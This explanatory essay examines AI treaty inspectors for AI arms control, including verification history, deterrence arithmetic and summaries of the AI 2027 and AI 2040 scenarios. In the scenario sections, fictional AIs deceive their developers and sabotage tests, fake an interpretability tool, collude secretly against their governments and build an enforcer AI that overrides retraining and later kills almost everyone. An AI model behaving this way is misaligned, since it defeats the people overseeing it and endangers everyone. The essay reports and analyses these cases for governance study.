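# Advanced AI as the treaty inspector in scenarios of AI arms control

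## Treaty verification and the argument for AI inspectors

In arms control, verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Governments have done this for nuclear weapons since the 1960s, using satellites, seismographs and visiting inspectors. Researchers have since proposed treaties to limit advanced artificial intelligence, and in several published scenarios of such treaties, AI does much of the checking. An AI inspector is an AI system whose output a state uses as evidence on whether another state is complying. The idea depends on older reasoning about why states need inspection and why they resist it.

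### How states check one another

Every check has an inspecting state and an inspected state, which technical papers call the verifier and the prover. In a two-sided treaty, each country is both. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, give verification three purposes. It finds violations so that someone can respond, deters governments that expect to be caught, and lets a complying state show that it is complying. An innocent state under suspicion therefore has its own reasons to want an inspector.

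Treaty verification relies mostly on three methods. A declaration is a state's own account of what it has and where. National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which it uses without the other side's permission. On-site inspection puts people or instruments inside the other side's facilities. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how nuclear treaties combined these methods in different proportions. The first US–Soviet limits on missiles relied largely on satellites. Under later treaties, each side declared the number, type and location of its weapons, then checked the other's list with satellites and with visits in which inspectors mostly took simple measurements. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which polices the spread of nuclear weapons, measures nuclear material at declared sites and follows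 up tips about undeclared ones.

Baker found no known major failure in the strongest verification system of each type. This offers limited reassurance, because those systems faced at most a few serious attempts at cheating, and undiscovered violations would not be in the record. Weaker systems did fail. Before the 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections.

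It is hard to give inspectors enough access to verify a treaty without also revealing other secrets. An inspector who visits a missile base to count missiles may also learn where the base is weak. Harack and colleagues note that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors because he feared they would expose the apparatus that protected his regime. Daley (2026) reports in *Proving the Negative* that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman attribute the rarity of arms control to this problem, because access good enough to reassure a rival is often good enough to help the rival in a later war. How serious the problem is depends on the technology. Missile silos are large and immobile and have one use, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. The plant around a fermenter is also full of commercial secrets, which is partly why the Biological Weapons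 Convention still has no standing inspection system.

### What a treaty on AI would limit

An agreement on AI needs something measurable to regulate, and most proposals start with compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, supplied mostly by specialised chips. Daley works with a sample treaty under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a set amount of compute and may not carry one out unmonitored. A treaty could instead limit what models can do. One of Baker's examples is a rule that training must stop once a model reaches a certain level of cyberattack skill on an agreed test. A treaty could also limit kinds of research. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which two countries stop work that makes AI more capable and continue work that makes it safer.

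*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two jobs that inspectors must do to verify each of these limits. They must check that the computing a state declares is what the state claims it to be. They must also check that the state has no covert project, meaning AI development hidden from the other parties. Such a project might run on the spare capacity of a known data centre, in a secret data centre, or across chips scattered over many small sites.

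Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on missiles. A satellite can count missile silos, but a trained model is a file, and a state can hardly prove that nobody has copied it. Algorithms are ideas and code, and Harack and colleagues think that monitoring the people who carry them is probably infeasible. The remaining option is to monitor compute, which is physical, draws power and exists in a finite quantity. The more of a country's chips inspectors can account for, the smaller any hidden project on the rest could be.

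Inspecting chips reveals less than inspecting missiles. The same cluster may serve a chatbot company, a military programme and an intelligence agency, so an inspection close enough to be informative exposes all of them. Harack and colleagues point out that even someone with plenty of data on hardware use struggles to tell what kind of workload (a particular job, such as training a model or answering users' requests) the machines are running. A developer can also split one large training run into many small workloads in different places. Limits on training compute become outdated as better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, and some models gain abilities by computing for longer when someone uses them, with no new training run for a monitor to notice. Inspectors can't vouch for the hardware either, since nobody can examine the whole structure of a leading-edge chip without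 destroying it.

Proving a negative is also difficult. A state can show that it has a capability by using it, but to show that it has no secret laboratory it must open many sites to inspection, and its rival can always ask to see another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a government might spend billions of dollars on evading the checks.

### How much detection is enough

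No inspectorate catches everything, and deterrence does not require it to. Suppose that a government which cheats gains G if it gets away with it and loses C if the other side catches it, both measured against what it would have had by complying. Let p be the probability that the other side catches it. The cheat's expected loss is then pC and its expected gain (1 − p)G, so cheating does not pay when

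pC > (1 − p)G.

Solving for p gives p > G/(G + C). With G = 10 and C = 5, p must exceed two thirds. At p = 0.6 the cheat expects to gain 4 and lose 3, and goes ahead. At p = 0.7 it expects to gain 3 and lose 3.5, and has no reason to cheat.

*Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), a paper in operational research, states the same condition in words. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) models inspection as a game in which the inspected party plans its violation around the inspector's habits. The relevant p is therefore the chance of catching a party that is trying to evade that particular inspector, which will usually be lower than the same instrument's detection rate in a test.

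Inspectors have little effect on G, the gain from cheating, or C, the loss from being caught. RAND's *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* warns that the risk of detection does not deter a government unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh the gains. If C is zero, no probability of detection p short of certainty is enough, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies checks on AI without specifying how to respond to a detected violation. A government that expects a lead in AI to bring lasting dominance might put G at 100, and with C still at 5, the required p rises above 95 percent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers a partial answer. If the treaty greatly lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would hurt both sides, a state that breaks it gives up that protection and so loses more by cheating. The inspecting state still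 has to guess how its rival sees G and C, and it can guess wrong.

Gan assigns illustrative payoffs to a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Complying is worth 2.5 to each country, a secret breakout that succeeds is worth 3.2, and one that the rival catches in time, which sets off an open race, is worth 1.0. The gain from cheating successfully, G, is therefore 0.7, the loss from being caught, C, is 1.5, and a 32 percent chance of detection is enough to deter. At that detection rate, a government that cheats anyway, because it has miscalculated or values winning more than the payoffs reflect, succeeds 68 percent of the time. A rival that wants to be safe, and not only to make cheating a bad bet, will want a detection chance well above 32 percent.

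Inspectors also have to detect cheating early enough for the finding to be useful. In Gan's example, a follower that starts cheating on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. Because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, a follower that waits two years needs only 5.7 months. Inspectors must then detect cheating at about twice the rate to have the same odds of catching it in time. From about month 19, the resources this takes outweigh what either country gains by cooperating, even before counting any secrets the monitoring reveals.

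The threat of punishment can lose credibility too. Gan also runs the model with much higher risks, including an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in an open race. At the start of the pause, the leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing. The follower can work this out, so no amount of monitoring deters it until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable.

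The condition does not account for innocent states. An inspector that accused everybody would catch every cheat, with p equal to 1, but would be useless. Inspectors therefore have two error rates. The miss rate, 1 − p, is the share of violations they fail to flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of innocent cases they flag. Where violations are rare, false alarms can far outnumber detected violations. Suppose a country has 1,000 data centres, one of them in breach of the treaty. An inspector with a false alarm rate of 1 percent will flag about ten innocent centres as well as the guilty one, and somebody then has to visit all eleven.

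### Three inspections or seven

In 1963 the nuclear powers could not agree on sending inspectors to the sites of suspected tests. American, British and Soviet diplomats had been trying since 1958 to ban all nuclear tests. They thought that sensors could detect explosions in the air, under water and in space well enough, but underground tests were harder. Goodby, who worked on the American side, recalls in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* that the seismographs of the time often could not tell a small underground test from an earthquake. A bomb set off in a large cavern might not register at all. An early estimate in the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* was that doubtful tremors might prompt as many as 100 demands for inspection a year, counting only those equivalent to five kilotons or more.

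Washington had wanted between 12 and 20 inspections a year on Soviet soil, then came down to between eight and ten. By 15 April 1963, when Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote jointly to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, it was asking for seven. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963) reproduces their letter, in which they compared that figure with the Soviet offer of three and wrote that the gap "should not be impossible to resolve".

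The disagreement was partly a misunderstanding. Khrushchev made his offer in December 1962 believing that an American envoy, Arthur Dean, had said two to four inspections would be enough. Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten, and no interpreter had been present. But each side also had a reason to hold to its number. Khrushchev often argued that more than three inspections amounted to spying, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history of the talks. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered to accept any reasonable precaution against espionage by inspectors on their way to a site. Goodby writes that Kennedy could not go as low as three because he believed the Senate would reject that number after hearing for so long that the country needed twenty.

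Daley reads both figures as political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept, not as numbers that came from seismologists. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the Soviet delegate uses much the same point against the United States, arguing that if Washington could halve its quota, the original quota had no foundation.

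A rough calculation suggests that the difference between seven inspections and three did matter, though less than either government claimed. Seven inspections spread at random over 100 doubtful tremors would reach any given one 7 percent of the time, and three would reach it 3 percent of the time. By the condition above, a 7 percent chance deters only a government that would lose more than 13 times as much from exposure as it would gain from a secret test. At 3 percent, the multiple is 32. These figures understate the inspectors' chances, because inspectors would have gone to the most suspicious tremors first and because a weapons programme needs a series of tests. Over ten secret tests in a year, the chance that at least one draws a visit is a little over half with seven inspections and about a quarter with three. Seven was better, but the calculation doesn't show that it was enough.

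On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer to allow two or three on-site inspections a year. The treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in August banned tests in the air, in space and under water. It did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors on the ground, and these continued.

### The argument in five premises

An AI treaty narrowed in the same way to what satellites can see would cover large buildings full of chips but very little of what happens inside them. The argument for AI inspectors is that they could prevent this narrowing.

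1. Rivals accept limits on AI only if cheating would probably come to light in time for a response.
2. Human inspectors and existing instruments cannot catch enough cheating at an acceptable cost in secrets.
3. Advanced AI can.
4. Each side will believe the AI inspector.
5. All this will hold before the world needs the limits.

If all five are true, AI inspectors put within reach a treaty that rivals would otherwise refuse.

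The first premise has exceptions. States signed the Biological Weapons Convention without any means of checking compliance, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Few governments are likely to be as unconcerned about a rival's secret lead in AI, so the premise seems sound here, though Gan warns that the "in time" condition gets harder to meet as chips accumulate.

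Unlike the other premises, premise 2 could be false without hurting the treaty. Harack and colleagues, like Baker, Kulp and colleagues, think that some mixture of secure chips, monitoring devices and human sources could eventually verify compliance. If they are right, AI inspectors would be convenient but not necessary. The other four premises must all be true. Someone who gives each of them an 80 percent chance, and treats them as independent, should give only about a 41 percent chance that all four are true.

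The third premise is that an AI should find more than human inspectors do while revealing less. A program could in principle read everything, report one agreed answer and then be deleted, whereas a human inspector cannot forget what he saw in a rival's data centre. But Daley argues that software able to spot a forbidden training run in innocuous compliance records can also work out from them how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's computing base is. Fearing this, the inspected state hands over less data, the inspecting state is left with more doubt and asks for more access, and a better monitor ends up making agreement harder. Whether that happens probably depends on who controls the AI and what information leaves with it, so premise 3 relies on premise 4.

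"Advanced AI can" also covers five separate jobs, and a system might be good at one and hopeless at another.

- As an analyst of intelligence, the AI searches satellite images, intercepted messages and other records for signs of a covert project.
- As an examiner inside data centres, it checks on the spot that a rival's chips are running the workloads that the rival declared.
- As an examiner of models, it tests a rival's model, or studies the model's internal workings, to find out what it can do and whether its developers have hidden anything in it.
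- As a lie detector for people, it judges whether officials and scientists are telling the truth when inspectors ask them about secret work.
- As a joint enforcer, it is an AI that the rivals build together, which watches over the treaty and itself acts against whichever side breaks it.

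## How published scenarios depict AI inspectors

No AI treaty exists, so the fullest accounts of an AI doing any of these five jobs are fictional. The two most detailed come from one team of forecasters, the AI Futures Project. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a forecast that follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month before splitting into two endings. Millions of people have read it, including the US vice-president, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends what the team thinks the United States and China ought to do. Its proposal, called Plan A, centres on a treaty between the two countries.

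AI 2027 doesn't endorse the treaties it depicts. Two of its appendices warn that neither ending is a recommendation, and that the happier one makes optimistic assumptions about how easily people can align AI, meaning make it pursue the goals they intend. Its team ran tabletop exercises while writing, and compares guessing the strategies of superhuman AIs to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. AI 2040 assumes that the American government chooses well, while other countries behave as they plausibly would, which includes cheating when it benefits them. The same team wrote both scenarios, so an idea that appears in both doesn't have two independent sources.

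### The deal that fails in December 2027

The two endings of AI 2027 differ in how the company OpenBrain handles Agent-4, a model that does AI research better than any human. Some of OpenBrain's staff suspect that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its developers did not intend. In the slowdown ending, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down and investigate. Engineers cut off the shared memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 had used to coordinate. Weaker models search the company's internal messages for lies the copies have told, and staff use those lies to train a lie detector. Researchers then isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its past research. The copies contradict one another on the details. With the detector, the researchers work out what Agent-4 has been hiding, and OpenBrain shuts it down.

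This domestic inspection is the story's clearest example of one that works. OpenBrain owns the model, the older copies and the message logs, and it can close any channel, while a foreign inspector would have none of these advantages.

By December 2027 the slowdown has cost OpenBrain its lead, but the US government has used emergency powers to consolidate American chips under its control, giving it five times DeepCent's computing power. China fears that the gap will become unbridgeable, so it wants both countries to slow down and is considering war if it can't get that. The diplomats discuss doing nothing, going to war, pausing AI development, merging both countries' research into one international project, or setting up a regulator modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Engineers on both sides have already been working on ways to enforce an agreement. The talks fail because neither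 government wants to look as if it is giving in and, whatever the engineers guess, neither believes that the technical mechanisms can guarantee the other's honesty. Washington then tightens its export controls and requires tamper-resistant devices, including location trackers, on all chips.

No AI inspects anything in this episode, although by then AIs do all the AI research in both countries. The team describes the main obstacle as political rather than technical. This obstacle is also the simplest form of premise 4, a failure of belief, and it concerns devices much easier to understand than an AI.

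Appendix S of AI 2027 lists four ways to verify such a deal:

- **Intelligence agencies** could look for large training runs with spies, hacking and satellites. The team considers this the most vulnerable method, because a country could train a model on a hidden server under very tight security.
- **A compute moratorium** would have both sides switch off their chips, and inspectors would check that the machines are off. This is the most reliable option because it is so simple, and it is extremely costly.
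- **Hardware-enabled mechanisms** are devices that report what a chip is doing. Each side would register its advanced chips with the other and let the other monitor them. The two would design the devices together, supervise their installation and send inspectors regularly to look for tampering.
- **AI-powered lie detection** would let each side ask the relevant members of the other's government whether they are breaking the treaty. The team concedes that current lie detectors work badly, but thinks that AIs doing the research at superhuman speed might solve the problem. Politicians would resist, since reliable detectors would harm their own ability to lie.

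In AI 2027, lie detection is the only verification method in which an AI does the inspecting. AIs act as engineers for the hardware devices. They have a plan to make the devices tamper-resistant and are confident that a reasonably aggressive scheme could work. The race ending includes intelligence analysis in a list of military ideas. Agent-4's successor could study the data that close to a million people in the US intelligence community now process, and give each item more attention. Nobody in the story uses this analysis to check a treaty.

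The moratorium and the hardware devices both leave room for hidden data centres. The team treats these as tolerable because it expects a secret cluster with 5 percent of the original computing power to do research roughly 5 percent as fast. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a research agenda that the team later published with its second scenario, estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would slow an intelligence explosion, the period in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, by a factor of six (80 percent interval 3.5 to 8). If the same relationship holds for deeper cuts, a cluster with 5 percent of the compute would progress at about 10 percent of the original speed, and perhaps as much as 20 percent. A hidden project would then be two to four times as fast as AI 2027 assumes.

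### A correct accusation that convinces nobody

After Agent-4, OpenBrain builds a new line of models whose reasoning its staff can at first read. By April 2028 this line has produced Safer-4, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best humans in every field). Its Chinese counterpart is DeepCent-2. The two governments hold another summit in June, where the two AIs in practice steer the negotiations. Some American delegates wear earpieces that relay Safer-4's advice, and the Chinese delegates consult DeepCent-2 on laptops.

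Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to be aligned. American diplomats say they can prove it if China gives them access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Chinese leaders suspect a ruse and decline. The Americans then offer tests that Safer-4 has designed and that China can run in its own data centres. Older Chinese models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, and ask how long it has been in charge of security across China's data centres. The talks make no further progress.

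The accusation is true, and a month later DeepCent-2 privately admits to Safer-4 that it is completely misaligned and cares nothing for China. An AI has examined the model and reached the right answer, but this makes no difference because the Chinese government can't tell an honest warning from a trick. The Americans had a motive to make the accusation whether or not it was true, since a rival that distrusts its best model may stop using it. A more accurate test would not have solved this problem, because Safer-4 could have invented a result if it had the weights, and DeepCent-2 could have interfered with any test run on Chinese machines.

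### A treaty behind the treaty

The two AIs break the deadlock. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 approaches Safer-4 behind the Chinese government's back, in some deniable form such as coded phrases in public writing. It wants power, computing resources and interesting research tasks, and is willing to betray China to get them. Safer-4, which unlike DeepCent-2 was successfully aligned, bargains on behalf of its American owners. They divide the resources of outer space, with most going to the American side. In return for a few extra percent of those resources, DeepCent-2 also agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government if it wants to.

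Neither AI trusts the other to keep the bargain, so they decide to design a new AI together, called Consensus-1, whose instruction to enforce the terms overrides any later order or attempt to retrain it. They will also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries will replace their old chips with these under standard international monitoring. They don't have to find every old chip, because once a large majority of the chips on both sides run the new AI, a government would have to win a civil war against its own machines before it could attack the other country.

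The AIs also write a public treaty, which the story calls a decoy. It gives both countries practically everything they want, and Consensus-1 enforces it along with the real one. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy, while Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House. The AIs make a compelling case that the treaty is verifiable, both governments accept it, and in August 2028 they begin replacing their chips. Factories switch to making tamper-evident chips. The two sides upgrade their data centres in step, so that neither gains by backing out, and they can replace the most important chips first. By October the new chips are a significant minority of all chips.

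Appendix P gives the reasoning behind this design. Once people can align a superintelligence with a written specification, they can align one with a treaty. The team calls this impossible today but easy once alignment is solved. Replacing existing infrastructure with machines that obey the treaty is harder, because each side has to check that the other is really doing it. But if one side reneges when the work is 30 percent complete, it has to fight the 30 percent of its own infrastructure that already obeys the treaty, as well as all of its rival's infrastructure. Keeping secret data centres also becomes risky, because the country's own treaty-bound machines will search for them and expose them.

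Consensus-1 raises two terms in the deterrence condition, the chance of detection and the penalty for getting caught, and both rise with the share of chips that run it. In the first weeks that share is small, so each government must rely on ordinary monitoring, which neither trusted in December 2027. The main change since then is that each now has a superintelligent adviser telling it that the treaty will hold.

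The monitoring cannot expose the secret bargain either, because it only confirms that Consensus-1 is on the chips, and Consensus-1 enforces both the decoy terms and the real ones. A footnote describes a possible way out. AIs might by then have developed excellent lie detectors for people, so officials in the White House, who know what DeepCent-2 is, could testify to it under one. But this would run into the same problem as the tests in June, because China would not trust a detector built by American AIs, and Chinese AIs might have sabotaged a Chinese one.

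The treaty prevents a war. Around 2030, however, pro-democracy protests spread in China, and the government's AI systems, including the adviser that recommended the treaty, sabotage its efforts to suppress the protests. Drones help carry out a bloodless coup, and elections follow.

### The same treaty in the race ending

In the other ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps going. Its next model, Agent-5, is loyal to Agent-4 and controls the evidence that reaches the oversight committee, partly through a fake tool for reading AI thoughts. China is three months behind, and its researchers have frightened its leader with a case that the AIs are misaligned, so he offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the US president that they shouldn't stop when they are winning, and he agrees.

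Each country's AI then helps create the crisis that a treaty will later settle. In early 2028 DeepCent-2 recognises what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same in Agent-5's place, and the two agree to support each other against the humans. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States in Beijing, and both countries arm.

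The two countries reach a deal in 2029, after much debate in which AIs advise both sides. The superintelligences propose replacing themselves with a "consensus" successor that would want both countries to flourish. Together they design this successor, Consensus-1, and its hardware under the motto "trust, but verify", and each country swaps its old chips for the new ones while international monitors watch. The deal is a real compromise, but it is between two misaligned AIs that would rather not fight each other. Consensus-1 inherits the distorted goals of both and has no rival. It waits, behaving well, until mid-2030, when it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

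International monitors would see much the same events in both endings of AI 2027. The countries replace their old chips with new ones, and tension between them falls. The monitors report accurately on the hardware. The outcomes differ because one of the AIs that designed Consensus-1 in the slowdown ending was aligned with some humans. The monitoring did not cover the designers' goals.

### Plan A starts with human auditors

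In AI 2040, the treaty comes first and any AI inspection comes later. According to *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, AI dominates the 2028 US presidential election and a major policy follows in 2029, which the AI 2040 team hopes will be Plan A. The team expects superintelligence in 2030 without Plan A and in 2040 with it.

The fullest account of verification is Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose writer contributed some of the scenario's text and stresses that the essay's opinions are personal. In the scenario, the United States and China each assume that the other will cheat as hard as it can. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is practical because few companies design AI chips and few factories make them. To find the existing chips, they locate the data centres the size of small cities that hold most of them and trace the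 rest through customer records. They then move the chips into licensed data centres, called whitesites, that the other side's auditors may enter.

Human auditors check that monitoring equipment is in place and that nobody has tampered with it. The equipment shows each side what the other's chips are doing. The team's methods include limiting the data that can pass between racks of chips, wiping the chips' memory at intervals, and re-running a sample of the work to check that the results match. None of this requires an AI to judge whether a government is honest. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology would take one or two years to develop.

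The team estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. In the discussion under *Suggestions For Further Work*, a reader quotes a more detailed estimate from the scenario's supplement on covert projects. It says that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. Because this is a share of the world's compute, it can't be compared directly with Astral Codex Ten's conclusion that at least 98.5 percent of China's own chips would be under audit. If China owned a fifth of the world's AI chips, for example, 1.4 percent of the world's total would be 7 percent of China's.

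Plan A doesn't rely on anyone finding the hidden 1.5 percent of chips. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's calculation that a project running on them would need more than a decade to win a decisive advantage. The declared stock of chips also grows much faster than a hidden one can. The team's median estimate of what a secret project could amass, before allowing for the chance of detection, is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a reader's review of the scenario, quotes an American cap for 2032 equivalent to 5 billion H100s. If the hidden stock stayed the same size, it would then be about 0.03 percent of the declared American stock.

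A drawback of this solution is that chips accumulate. In Gan's model of a pause, growing stocks of chips shortened the time a cheat needed to catch up. Tom Davidson, a critic of Plan A, similarly calls the accumulating chips "dry tinder", because governments could quickly redirect them into a race if the agreement collapsed. Part of the team's answer is to let each side destroy the other's computing power if the deal breaks down, which raises C, the loss from being caught. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* admits having trouble working out how to analyse that threat.

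A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that someone might find an algorithm that makes dangerous AI possible on modest hardware. Plan A slows algorithmic research, but it also requires companies to publish their research, so hidden projects learn whatever everyone else learns. The team accepts this because publishing research doesn't give hidden projects more chips. Publication also helps with inspection, because a company that has already published its algorithms has fewer secrets that a visiting auditor could take.

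### Where AI enters Plan A

*Plan A by AI 2040* points out that AI's ability to enforce a deal will be fairly weak when the deal needs to start, and will grow later. In the early 2030s both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts, and put millions or billions of AIs at that level to work on alignment and other problems.

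AIs from other companies and countries watch everything a developer's AIs do and pass anything suspicious to human monitors. The connections out of the data centres are so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. Smart humans, along with AIs playing the part of misaligned ones, constantly test the security. Developers keep the AIs' written reasoning readable, and monitors read it.

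The watchers' job is narrower than treaty inspection. They look for AIs that are trying to escape or deceive, although they might also notice one secretly working for a government. The team's earlier scenario, AI 2027, gives a reason to doubt the watchers, because in both endings the American and Chinese AIs make a private bargain with each other. Plan A's defence is that its AIs are only as capable as the best humans, and that their human overseers assume some of them may be misaligned. Astral Codex Ten says that none of these mechanisms would control a true superintelligence.

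Lie detection gives AI a more direct part in verification. In AI 2040, lie detectors for AIs become reliable in 2037, according to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*. The review also quotes the scenario's prediction that lie detectors for humans will make international agreements more stable than ever, because anyone who plans to cheat will need an excuse for refusing to prove that they aren't cheating. A refusal therefore also counts as evidence. Governments would have to agree to the questioning beforehand, and the scenario's team doubted in Appendix S of AI 2027 that politicians would. The reviewer thinks the scenario's hopefulness depends rather heavily on lie detection, and gives about a 70 percent chance that it becomes reliable in time.

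The treaty itself depends less on AI lie detection. *Suggestions For Further Work* classes lie detectors and privacy-preserving AI auditing as "AI Silver Bullet" technologies against covert projects, and calls for speeding up both. It acknowledges that lie detectors have drawbacks, and adds the condition that developers work openly enough to prevent any one government from capturing the technology. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in a comment reproduced by thezvi that verification and very strong transparency are the core of Plan A and would help a great deal even if governments carried out the rest badly. By this account, a government could adopt Plan A while doubting that AI lie detection will ever work.

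The scenario ends with AIs acting as something close to a joint enforcer. Around 2040, once people are very certain that AIs are aligned, they give AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Presidents and party leaders still decide policy, but an AI would refuse an order to launch missiles for no reason. The handover is meant partly to remove the risk that somebody breaks the deal. It comes after about eleven years of audits and alignment research, whereas in AI 2027 the enforcer is introduced along with the treaty.

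### Futures without an AI inspector

AI 2040 also sketches alternatives to its own plan. Three of them, as thezvi lists them, have no treaty to inspect. In Plan B, the United States sabotages other countries' AI projects to buy time. In Plan C, it uses its lead to work on safety, roughly as in the slowdown ending of AI 2027. In Plan D, it races to superintelligence.

Plan S is a nearly complete halt to frontier AI research. In the passage that *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes, all major nations ban the research and computer scientists come to see it as taboo, as biologists see human cloning, slowing progress at least tenfold. The passage gives AI no role in inspection. The reviewer doubts that a taboo would be enough, because the line between legitimate and forbidden research would be fuzzy, and expects a tenfold slowdown to require massive, intrusive surveillance aided by AI. There may be only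 a modest window between when AI can enforce such a slowdown and when the slowdown comes too late, and governments would find it hard to time. In some variants of Plan S, research resumes only when lie detectors become available.

AI must also become good enough to do an inspector's work. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* includes a future, running to 2029, in which it doesn't. Developers exhaust the high-quality data on the internet, extra computing power brings sharply diminishing returns, and AI agents struggle with complex tasks that take many steps. In one version, "A bright winter", progress is slower and access to AI is widespread. In the other, "Decentralised mayhem", there are cyberattacks and trust collapses. Premise 3 would fail in either version, though governments would also have less reason to fear a rival's lead. The assumption about agents has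 held up poorly, given how quickly coding agents came into wide use in early 2026. Astral Codex Ten counts that development among the successes of AI 2027.

*Suggestions For Further Work* lists an arms-control agreement on chips and a single international AI project among the plans that nobody has publicly worked through in nearly as much depth as Plan A. Writing scenarios for these plans might reveal other uses for an AI inspector, or show that the plans don't need one.

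### The scenarios compared

| Scenario | Role of AI | Year | Who trusts it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, slowdown ending, first talks | None | December 2027 | Neither government trusts the technical mechanisms | No deal |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending, summit | Examiner of the rival's model | June 2028 | The Americans trust Safer-4; the Chinese trust tests that their own older models ran | Stalemate |
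| AI 2027, slowdown ending, treaty | Joint enforcer (Consensus-1) | From July 2028 | Both governments, on the advice of their own AIs | Peace, then a coup in China around 2030 |
| AI 2027, race ending | Joint enforcer (Consensus-1) | 2029 | Both governments | A sham; Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030 |
| AI 2040, start of the treaty | None; human auditors and monitoring equipment | 2029 | Each side trusts its own auditors | AI development continues under shared limits |
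| AI 2040, later years | Watcher of other AIs; lie detector | 2030s | Both sides, with human monitors as a check | More stable agreements, then a handover of some powers to AI around 2040 |
| AI 2040, Plan S | None in the scenario; surveillance in the reviewer's view | No fixed date | Not specified | AI progress at least ten times slower |
| Centre for Future Generations, stalled AI | None | To 2029 | Not applicable | Widespread access to AI, or cyberattacks and lost trust |

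## AI that analyses satellite images and intelligence

In this role, each state runs its own AI on evidence it has gathered itself, to look for a covert project by the other side. The AI becomes part of the state's national technical means, alongside its satellites and spies. The rival never has to trust it, admit it to a building or even know that it exists. Premise 4, that each side will believe the AI inspector, is easier to meet here than in any other role because each government only has to believe its own system. The Chinese firm MizarVision already does something similar, using AI to track American forces in publicly available Western satellite images, according to a source in China's private defence industry cited by the Daily Herald.

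Other governments and the public also have to believe the AI's finding. The loss a cheat suffers from being caught, C in the deterrence condition, depends partly on whether allies join in sanctions and whether voters accept a confrontation. Governments dislike publishing the evidence that would persuade allies and voters, because it can reveal what their satellites can do. Morić and Korda (2025), in *Inspections without Inspectors*, give the example of a classified photograph of a failed Iranian missile launch that President Trump tweeted in 2019. Outside analysts used the camera angle and the shadows to work out which American satellite had probably taken it, and that the satellite could resolve details of about 10 centimetres. Morić and Korda recommend commercial images, which a government can publish without exposing its own satellites.

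An AI's verdict is harder to share than a photograph. *Arms control and EDT*, a teaching unit on emerging military technology, calls it an open question whether treaty members would accept analysis from opaque algorithms. The AI would therefore be most useful if it identified locations that others could check for themselves. Nuclear inspections offer a route for such leads, since the International Atomic Energy Agency follows up tips about undeclared sites from national intelligence agencies, as Baker describes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*.

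### From raw records to a list of sites

An AI inspector could search data that a state can collect without the other side's consent. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists several kinds, including satellite and infrared images, electricity use, customs data and financial transactions. Radar satellites can also take images at night and through cloud. Heat images are getting sharper. In December 2025 the British satellite company SatVu released one with a resolution of 3.5 metres that shows a working data centre in Rockdale, Texas (SatVu, 2025). The site belongs to a bitcoin miner. Bitcoin mines also turn a great deal of electricity into heat, so a heat image alone may not distinguish them from AI data centres.

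Next, the AI looks for change. Software can compare radar images from two dates and pick out ground that vehicles or diggers have disturbed, even if no satellite was overhead at the time. A state can then compare the changes with what its rival has declared. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* made this kind of comparison by hand for a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed that parts of the foundations were still missing, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

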